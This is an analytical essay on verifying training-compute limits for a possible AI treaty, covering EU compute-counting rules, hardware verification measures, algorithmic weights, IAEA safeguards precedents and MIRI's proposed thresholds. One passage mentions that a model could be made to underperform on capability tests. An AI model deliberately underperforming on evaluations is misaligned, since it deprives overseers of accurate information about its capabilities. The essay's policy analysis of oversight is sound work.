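The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can calculate it from the design of the model and the amount of data. For an ordinary large Transformer with P parameters and D tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, the usual approximation again applies:

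C ≈ 6 × P × D

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work back through the model and adjust it. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the average share of that speed the chips reached. One of the European Commission's examples used 370,000 H100 chip-hours. At 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

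It is hard to say how closely the two methods agree, because the Commission never applies both to the same model. Of its eight examples, six are estimated from the model's design and two from the hardware. One example suggests that the gap can be large. The model trained on H100s has a billion parameters, so to reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the first formula it would need about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the list. More probably, the chips ran well below half speed or spent much of their time on work that the formula leaves out, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate.

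The guidelines accept any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, and developers have to document their assumptions. With that margin, a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could come from a run on either side of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The uncertainty for fuel pellets is about a hundredth of that 30%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the pellet figure is a standard deviation and the 30% is a tolerance.

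#### Which operations count

The parties need to agree on what compute to include before anyone can check the total. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives examples, but considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly.

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Every operation that directly contributes to adjusting the parameters | Tests of the model, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
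| Generating training data that isn't public, including data the developer throws away | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the models that a developer merges into the new one | Training a larger model that the new one is distilled from |
| | Experiments that only taught the staff something |
| | Training separate models that score the main model's answers |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

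Some of these exclusions would greatly affect a weighted unit. A distilled model would look very efficient, because the EU count leaves out the training run of the larger model it was distilled from. The count also leaves out compute used in research that produces a better training method, even though the algorithmic factor would include the benefit.

The last exclusion complicates inspection. Training uses intermediate results from the prediction step to adjust a model's parameters, and developers who are short of memory discard these results and calculate them again. If a developer recalculates all of them, each token takes about eight operations per parameter instead of six. A perfect counter on the chips would then show a third more than the correct legal figure, and the inspector would have to find out why.

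The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so an inspector who knows only the number of chips and hours has to ask which number format the chips used.

For now, the EU checks these figures mainly by requesting information from developers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. The office can also evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine gives companies a reason to answer truthfully, but would not have the same effect on a state that had decided to break a treaty.

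### What inspectors could confirm for themselves

In a 2026 survey, Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level measures by how close they are to use. The table lists those most relevant to a compute figure and what an inspector could learn from each.

| Measure | What it could confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | How many chips of which type a customer rented, and for how long | Usable now |
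| Power monitoring | That a site is running a large computing load | Usable now |
| Physical inspection | That the declared chips are there | Usable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | That the chips are probably training an AI model | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| Chip registries and location checks | Which chips exist and roughly where they are | Near-term |
| Counters on the chip | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research |
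| Attestation by secure hardware | That a declared program ran, or that a run stayed below a limit | Needs research |
| Replaying logged parts of a run | That the logged process produced the model | Needs research |

With the measures usable now, inspectors can establish the number of chips (N), the length of the run (L) and the chips' peak speed (H) in the hardware formula, but not utilisation (U). Suppose they confirm that a developer used 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so inspectors can rule out a higher figure in that format. The run passes 10^25 FLOP only if utilisation was above 39%, and inspectors would have to rely on the developer's logs to check that.

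This upper limit is still useful because inspectors can stop checking if a developer's chips could not have reached the trigger even at full speed. But each cloud company's billing records cover only its own customers, and a developer with its own data centre has no outside supplier keeping records of its use.

Power use gives a much rougher figure. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, and a weather model of the same size could draw as much. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Software that analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to mislead it.

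Counters on the chip would fill the gap in the hardware formula. Nvidia built some into H100s for finding faults. The owner can access them through the chip's control software, so they would help an honest developer document a run but would not convince a suspicious state. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years until enough chips had it. By that estimate, if work started today, inspectors could use such counters widely in five and a half to eight years.

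Secure hardware could in principle also certify a fact about a training run without revealing the program or data. The H100 has a version of this feature, but according to Ansari it did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands. He thinks the measures a treaty would need most are the least mature. He also argues that they don't have to be impossible to defeat. It may be enough that tampering leaves traces, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

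### Checking the algorithmic factor

All of this concerns only the raw count. Effective compute multiplies that count by the algorithmic factor A, so a percentage error in A causes the same percentage error in the result. Errors in A don't double, as errors in enrichment do, but they start out much larger. Suppose a developer declares 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP, and inspectors trust the raw count to within 30% and A to within a factor of three. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Even a factor of three may be optimistic, since central estimates of the yearly gain run from about 2 to about 60.

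Inspectors could check A by examining the training method. They would read the code, look at how the developer selected its data, and find the matching class in the treaty's list. They would also need proof that this was the code that ran, which depends on the secure hardware described above. Such hardware could record a digital fingerprint of the training data, which inspectors could later use to confirm that the developer had not swapped the data. But the fingerprint would not measure the data's quality, which may account for much of A.

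Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and record which data it used between them. Inspectors would then rerun some of the intervals and check whether the results match the saved copies. If the records were false for 5% of the intervals, checking 60 chosen at random would find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. For a run of 10^26 FLOP split into 10,000 equal intervals, those 60 checks would cost about $420,000 at the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed. The IAEA also relies on random sampling, which INFCIRC/153 recommends as a way to save money.

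Ansari rates this method as needing research, because nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure. Even a successful replay would show only that the developer used the declared method and number of operations. To find how many operations the reference method would have needed for the same result, inspectors would still have to compare the two methods on runs close in size to the trigger.

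The remaining option is to test the finished model and work backwards to A. Inspectors wouldn't need to see the training method, but the result would come too late to decide whether to license the training, and a developer could make its model underperform on the tests. By contrast, the EU guidelines expect some estimates of raw compute to be made before training ends, and give this as one reason for the 30% margin.

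A treaty could address the timing problem by licensing a training run on a provisional weight and testing the model after training. If the test gave a higher weight, the developer would have to meet the stricter duties before using or releasing the model. This would protect the public from a deployed model, but not from harm during training or from theft of the model before the test.

### Keeping training methods secret

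INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may share what it learns only with its Board and the staff who need the information for their work. It can ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors read the documents on the state's premises and leave them there. A state may refuse individual inspectors, although repeated refusals go to the Board.

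Regulators face the same conflict. A company that asks the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for special handling of a sensitive document must give a full statement of its reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA. The European Commission promises to protect trade secrets it obtains while supervising AI developers.

Most of these rules could go into an AI treaty almost unchanged. Inspectors could read code in a room at the developer's offices without taking copies. Ansari describes a proposal to replay parts of a run on a neutral cluster of chips that both sides trust, so that neither has to hand its model to the other.

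The comparison with nuclear material fails when part of the process is secret. Under the nuclear rules, a state can ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out without seeing the step itself. This works for an enrichment plant because inspectors can measure the uranium that comes out, and the weighting depends only on its enrichment. Inspectors could draw the same kind of boundary around a training run and measure the chip-hours going in and the model coming out. But they could then calculate A only after training, from the model's performance. To calculate it earlier, they would have to see the secret parts of the training process.

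Training methods are also easier to leak than most industrial secrets. A rival who learned the details of a centrifuge would still need years and a specialised factory to copy it, but a good training idea might fit into one conversation and save a competitor a large part of its next compute bill. Developers would therefore have reason to resist even inspectors they considered honest. Governments might also object because a leak would help other developers train dangerous models with less compute, which would weaken the limit the inspectors were enforcing.

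### Rules that make a weight harder to exploit

Any weighted limit gives the parties a reason to report their work in a class with a lower weight, or as several smaller items. Better measurement reduces this problem, and drafters can reduce it further by specifying in advance which items inspectors must add together.

Safeguards law adds up successive shipments to the same state over three months, while the EU guidelines add up operations connected to the same model. If a developer merges existing models into a new one, the compute that trained them counts towards the total. If it generates 100 samples of training data and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission's draft rules on high-risk AI take a similar approach, though they concern a system's purpose and not its compute. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that a product made up of several AI systems can count as one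 system, so that splitting it up doesn't change its legal class.

Adding up compute by model is fairer than adding up everything a developer trains in a given period, because several small models aren't equivalent to a large one. But inspectors would have to establish which runs contributed to which model, and proving this requires the same logs and secure hardware that aren't ready. Inspectors can calculate a developer's total for a period from just the number of chips and the hours the chips ran. A treaty could start with this cruder total and let a developer show, at its own expense, that particular runs were unrelated.

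A weighted total also needs a rule for runs whose stages have different weights. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a stage with a weight of 2 and 10^24 FLOP on a stage with a weight of 8. Weighting each stage separately gives 1.8 × 10^25. Applying the higher weight to the whole run gives 4.8 × 10^25. The stricter rule would overstate the totals of many honest developers, but developers would gain much less by reporting operations under the lighter stage.

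The most useful safeguard is a second limit on raw compute, which applies whatever the weight. INFCIRC/66 does something similar when operators blend uranium, by requiring a minimum number of fissionable atoms in addition to the effective kilograms. For training compute, with a weighted trigger T and a raw floor F, the rule would be

duty applies when C × A ≥ T or C ≥ F

Suppose the weighted trigger T is 10^26 FLOP and the floor F is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP with a declared factor of 1 would be below the trigger but above the floor, so its developer would have the full duties. Inspectors could enforce the floor without knowing anything about the training method. They would not need a utilisation figure either if the available chips could not have reached the floor even at full utilisation.

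The floor only limits how far a run with a wrong weight can exceed the trigger undetected. A run just under 3 × 10^25 FLOP whose true factor was 20 would have an effective compute of almost 6 × 10^26, six times the trigger. Lowering the floor to 10^25 would cut this to twice the trigger. It would also bring every developer that used more than 10^25 FLOP under the treaty, however inefficiently they used it, giving the treaty much the same scope as the EU's existing unweighted rule.

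## Who would set the weights, and how could they be changed?

A floor on raw compute limits the damage from a wrong weight, but someone still has to correct the weight. The nuclear agreements make that nearly impossible, because no body can change the weights for every state at once. The effective kilogram's weights are the same in the IAEA's 2022 glossary as in its 1965 system. Safeguards have lasted with fixed weights because uranium doesn't change. But an AI treaty whose weights needed every party's consent would probably be out of date within a year or two, because training methods keep changing. Negotiators would have to settle who may revise the weights, how quickly, and which weights apply during a dispute.

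### Why nobody changes the nuclear weights

Each state's safeguards agreement contains its own definition of the effective kilogram. Under the IAEA's template, an agreement stays in force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so there is no fixed expiry date at which the parties would have to renegotiate. If the Board of Governors rewrote the template, the new text would apply only to states that had not yet signed. Rewriting the IAEA's glossary would not bind even those states, since the IAEA says the glossary has no legal status.

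Under paragraph 23 of INFCIRC/153, either the state or the agency can ask for talks on amending their safeguards agreement, and both must accept any amendment. A state can opt for a simplified procedure for changes to Part II, which deals with how safeguards are applied. Part II includes the definitions, so the simplified procedure would presumably cover changes to the effective kilogram. The state must still consent to a change, but the procedure makes it easier to do so.

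The agency would then have to repeat the process with most of the 191 states that have safeguards agreements. Some would be slow even if they didn't object. The Board approved Belize's agreement in February 1986, but the second of its two signatures came in August 1992, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Belize and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). One small country's first agreement is weak evidence about amendments, but it gives a rough idea of how long they could take.

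Other states would object, because the weights affect how much inspection they have to accept. Suppose the agency multiplied the weight of reactor fuel by five, which would match the scale for exemptions. The uranium fuel plant in the earlier example, which ships 400 tonnes a year at 4%, would go from 640 to 3,200 effective kilograms. Its government would have to accept a rise in the plant's inspection ceiling from 356 to 1,380 man-days a year and would get nothing in return.

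While only some states had accepted the change, states would weight the same fuel differently. If a state on the new scale shipped 100 kg of uranium enriched to 5% to a state on the old one, the exporter would count 1.25 effective kilograms and have to notify the agency in advance, while the importer would count 0.25 and would not have to.

Some other numbers in the system are easier to change.

| Change | Where the rule is | Who has to agree |
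|---|---|---|
| A weight in the effective kilogram | Paragraph 23 | The IAEA and each state |
| The ceiling on routine inspections | Paragraph 80 | The IAEA and each state, once the Board finds the change reasonable |
| Larger exemption limits | Paragraph 37 | The Board, for all states at once |
| A new type of nuclear material | Paragraph 112 | The Board, then each state |
| The size of a significant quantity | No figure in the agreement | The IAEA |

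The exemption limits are the only thing the Board can change for all states at once, and paragraph 37 lets it raise them but not lower them. The quickest change available under the template therefore allows more material to be exempted from safeguards.

The significant quantity is the more useful precedent. The agreements use the term without a number, so the IAEA could adopt its expert panel's estimates without asking each state. A treaty on training compute could likewise state a general duty and leave the figures to a technical document. The figures could then be revised, though they might not be. The agency still uses 8 kg for plutonium, despite the argument that this is eight times too high.

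The agency has adapted mostly by changing how it uses its inspection time. Between 1988 and 1995 it drew up criteria for how often and how thoroughly to check each type of facility, and it has since moved towards a separate approach for each state. It bases each approach on six factors, including the state's fuel cycle, the quality of its accounting system and the agency's past experience there. The model for additional agreements that the Board approved in 1997 gave inspectors more information and access but kept the effective kilogram. Under that model, a place that customarily uses one effective kilogram or less is still a "location outside facilities".

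### Two materials that never got a weight

The definitions of source material and special fissionable material in the IAEA's Statute leave out two elements that pose a hazard, neptunium and americium. Both form in nuclear reactors, and a state can separate neptunium from a reprocessing plant's streams or from high-level waste. The IAEA writes that isotopes of americium may be usable in a nuclear explosive.

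In April 1999, *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste*, by the anti-nuclear information service WISE, reported a warning from the nuclear analyst David Albright. He said a state without nuclear weapons could extract both materials at a civilian plant, while fully complying with its safeguards agreement, and build up significant quantities that inspectors could not reach. WISE expected that adding the materials to the definition would take time, and reported that the agency planned more monitoring in the meantime.

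The Statute lets the Board add materials, but under paragraph 112 of INFCIRC/153, an addition made after a state's agreement enters into force applies to that state only once it accepts the addition. The most important acceptances would have to come from states with reprocessing plants, which would also face the extra inspection. Acceptance alone wouldn't give a new material a weight, because paragraph 104 lists only plutonium, uranium and thorium. For example, 100 kg of separated neptunium would still count as zero effective kilograms until the agency and the state amended that paragraph too.

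So the agency worked around the definition with a monitoring scheme for the states concerned, set out in papers for the Board from 1998 and 1999. Under the scheme, the agency collects information on the separated materials and checks that plants able to separate them are running as declared. The 2022 glossary still describes it as a separate scheme.

An AI treaty would face the same situation far more often. If a new training method got a weight only once each party accepted it, the country where the method was invented could keep using it at the old weight by not answering. A separate monitoring scheme might cover such a method, as one did for neptunium. But chemists can identify neptunium in a sample, and inspectors have no comparable test for an unpublished training method.

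### Numbers that one body can change

Export controls on computers changed much faster. The Wassenaar states agreed on a new formula, adjusted peak performance, and the United States put it into force within months. They could replace the old formula that quickly partly because it governed only what each state would sell, so the change didn't require any of them to let in more inspectors.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act gives one institution, the European Commission, the power to change the compute threshold for all 27 member countries without going through the full legislative process. The article gives two reasons for a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but they may justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers reach it, which a regulator short of staff might take as a reason to raise it.

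The weights would be slowest to change if they were written into the main text of a treaty. An amendment to the NPT must be ratified by a majority of its parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. A comparable rule for AI would give a veto to the governments whose companies train the largest models.

### Holding the methods still

MIRI's draft treaty tries to avoid the need for weights by keeping training algorithms from becoming more efficient. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring from 10^22, and restricts research that would make training more efficient. If the restrictions work, a given amount of compute will produce roughly the same capability from one year to the next. MIRI argues that training compute tracks capability reasonably well, "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted".

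MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Nobody can calculate how much compute would produce a dangerous capability either, because scaling laws predict only test loss and assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

MIRI therefore describes its own figures as a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 operations, with the methods and data available when the treaty begins, are too few to train a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). It is also betting that secret research won't reduce the requirement to 10^22, below which nobody would be watching.

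MIRI wants a wide margin because so much is unknown. It set the limit below the training compute of the frontier models of the time, even though it judged that those models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier, had used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. People could keep using models from before the treaty, however much compute those models had used, and the draft leaves room for exceptions for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

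Much of the margin could disappear in the one to two years that MIRI expects to pass before the treaty begins. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what would have taken 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, about the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. If it falls tenfold a year, the equivalent would be 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. MIRI is aware of this and would let the parties modify the thresholds as needed, but it proposes no formula. Slow negotiations would also benefit frontier developers, since every large model they finished in the meantime would stay in use.

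When MIRI posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that its limit of 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, so policymakers could reply that their own laws don't count such a model as a frontier one. The commenter suspected that the legal thresholds were based on political feasibility rather than safety analysis, and MIRI replied that its post was meant to supply some of that analysis. The political gap is wider than the numerical one, because a developer who crosses the EU's threshold has to notify regulators and test the model, while one who crossed MIRI's would be breaking a ban.

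A second commenter wanted the treaty to start from what governments can enforce. This commenter thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough for a superintelligence, and one H100 could do that much computing in little more than a day. Nobody could police computing on that scale, the commenter argued, so governments should plan on not having to. MIRI accepts that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but it gave this little weight. The commenter's objection is a good one against compute limits in general, but it helps less in choosing between 10^24 and 10^26, because both limits would fail if 10^20 were enough.

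### When the threshold reaches small clusters

Even if 10^20 is far too pessimistic today, the threshold could fall toward it. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argued in August 2026 that continued algorithmic progress would force governments to keep lowering the threshold, until clusters too small to monitor could train dangerous models. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one.

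How soon this happens depends on the rate of progress. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, can perform about 4.1 × 10^22 operations in 30 days at full 16-bit speed. Suppose 10^24 FLOP is the right limit at the start. The table shows how long it would take before a model with the same capability could be trained in a month on 16 H100s, or on one.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | A month on 16 H100s | A month on one H100 |
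|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | after 2.9 years | after 5.4 years |
| 10-fold | after 1.4 years | after 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | after 9 months | after 1.5 years |

Beyond that point, lowering the number in the treaty achieves little unless inspectors can also find small clusters. Barnett therefore expects that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He acknowledges that these limits would be hard to check. Governments could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, and he thinks relatively few people can currently advance the frontier. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state may be no more willing to open a classified research programme to inspectors than a military data centre. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring researchers will be much less useful.

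Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and says the same of training a dangerous model, because no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A threshold set too high is therefore harder to correct than one set too low, since the parties may discover the mistake only after someone has trained a dangerous model. They can raise a threshold that is too low, although by MIRI's own account they will have lost a great deal of useful AI in the meantime. Barnett sees no reliable sign that would warn governments in advance, and concludes that they should act early. On this argument, a panel that lowered thresholds only on firm proof would tend to act too late.

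### A falling schedule with numbers

Negotiators could instead agree on the reductions in advance. A schedule of falling thresholds has the same effect as a table of yearly weights, and it does not need a vote for each reduction. For example, a treaty could start with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and divide it by three every year. The third column below gives the number of H100s that could reach each year's threshold in 30 days at full 16-bit speed. The last two columns give the threshold needed to keep covering the same capability if efficiency instead grew twofold or tenfold a year.

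| Year | Threshold in the treaty | H100s for 30 days | Needed at 2-fold a year | Needed at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3,900 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,300 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 433 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 145 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 48 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 10^21 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 16 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10^20 |

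If the true rate is tenfold, a developer in year 3 can use 37 times as much compute as it should before any duty applies. If the true rate is twofold, the treaty that year covers runs that use less than a third of the compute that should trigger it. By year 5, the threshold is about 400 times too high at the tenfold rate and between seven and eight times too low at the twofold rate.

Even a schedule that lowered the threshold at the right rate would eventually stop working. In year 5 the threshold would be down to what 16 H100s can do in a month, so the parties would have to start monitoring very small clusters or accept that the limit no longer held. They would do well to decide in advance which they intend to do.

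A review could correct the rate, but the later the correction came, the more the threshold would have to change. If the parties agreed in year 2 that the true rate was tenfold a year, they would have to cut the threshold from 1.1 × 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in one step. A developer halfway through a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would then be over the threshold. The treaty could apply the threshold in force on the day training began, but developers would then start runs early and keep them going. A time limit for finishing runs under the old threshold, such as six months, would prevent most of this.

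### Four designs compared

The table sets the schedule beside three other ways of dealing with drift.

| Design | Who decides | How fast | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The negotiators, and after them every party | Years, if ever | Developers with the newest methods |
| Schedule of falling thresholds | The negotiators, once | Every year, automatically | Whichever side the agreed rate happens to favour |
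| Weights revised by a technical body | Experts, probably with a vote by the parties | Months to a couple of years | Developers whose current weight is too low |
| Raw trigger followed by capability tests | Whoever runs and judges the tests | Weeks or months for each model | Developers who can use a model while its tests are pending |

For training methods, fixed weights have little to offer except that everyone can plan around them.

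Under a fixed threshold, a government that wants a tighter limit needs the others to agree. A schedule tightens the limit automatically, so a government that wants relief is the one that needs agreement. Negotiators may also find a rate of tightening easier to accept before they know whose companies it will hurt most. The drawback is that a schedule treats every developer's method as equally efficient.

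A technical body could in principle distinguish between methods and respond to a breakthrough that no schedule foresaw. But it would depend on evidence from developers, and those with the most efficient methods would have the least reason to share it. It also couldn't reach a figure by measurement alone. Anson Ho's estimate for Epoch AI is that efficiency improves between 2-fold and 50-fold a year (80% range), so experts who started from 10^25 FLOP could justify anything from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 after a single year. The choice within that range depends on how much risk the parties will tolerate, which is a decision for governments. They could make it beforehand, for instance by instructing the experts to use a rate that the experts think progress has only a one-in-five chance of exceeding.

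The voting rule is harder to choose. If the experts' proposals need unanimous approval, each state has the same veto as under the safeguards agreements. If a majority can bind the rest, the states with the most advanced AI industries may not join. One compromise is to let the threshold keep falling at the agreed rate, even during a deadlock, unless the parties approve a different figure.

Capability tests don't need an algorithmic factor. The raw compute trigger only decides which models to test, so parties can set it low and revise it less often, though some of the testing will be unnecessary. But tests come too late for MIRI's purpose, and they have to be revised as models improve. Somebody also has to set the pass mark, and governments that could not agree on a weight might disagree just as much about that.
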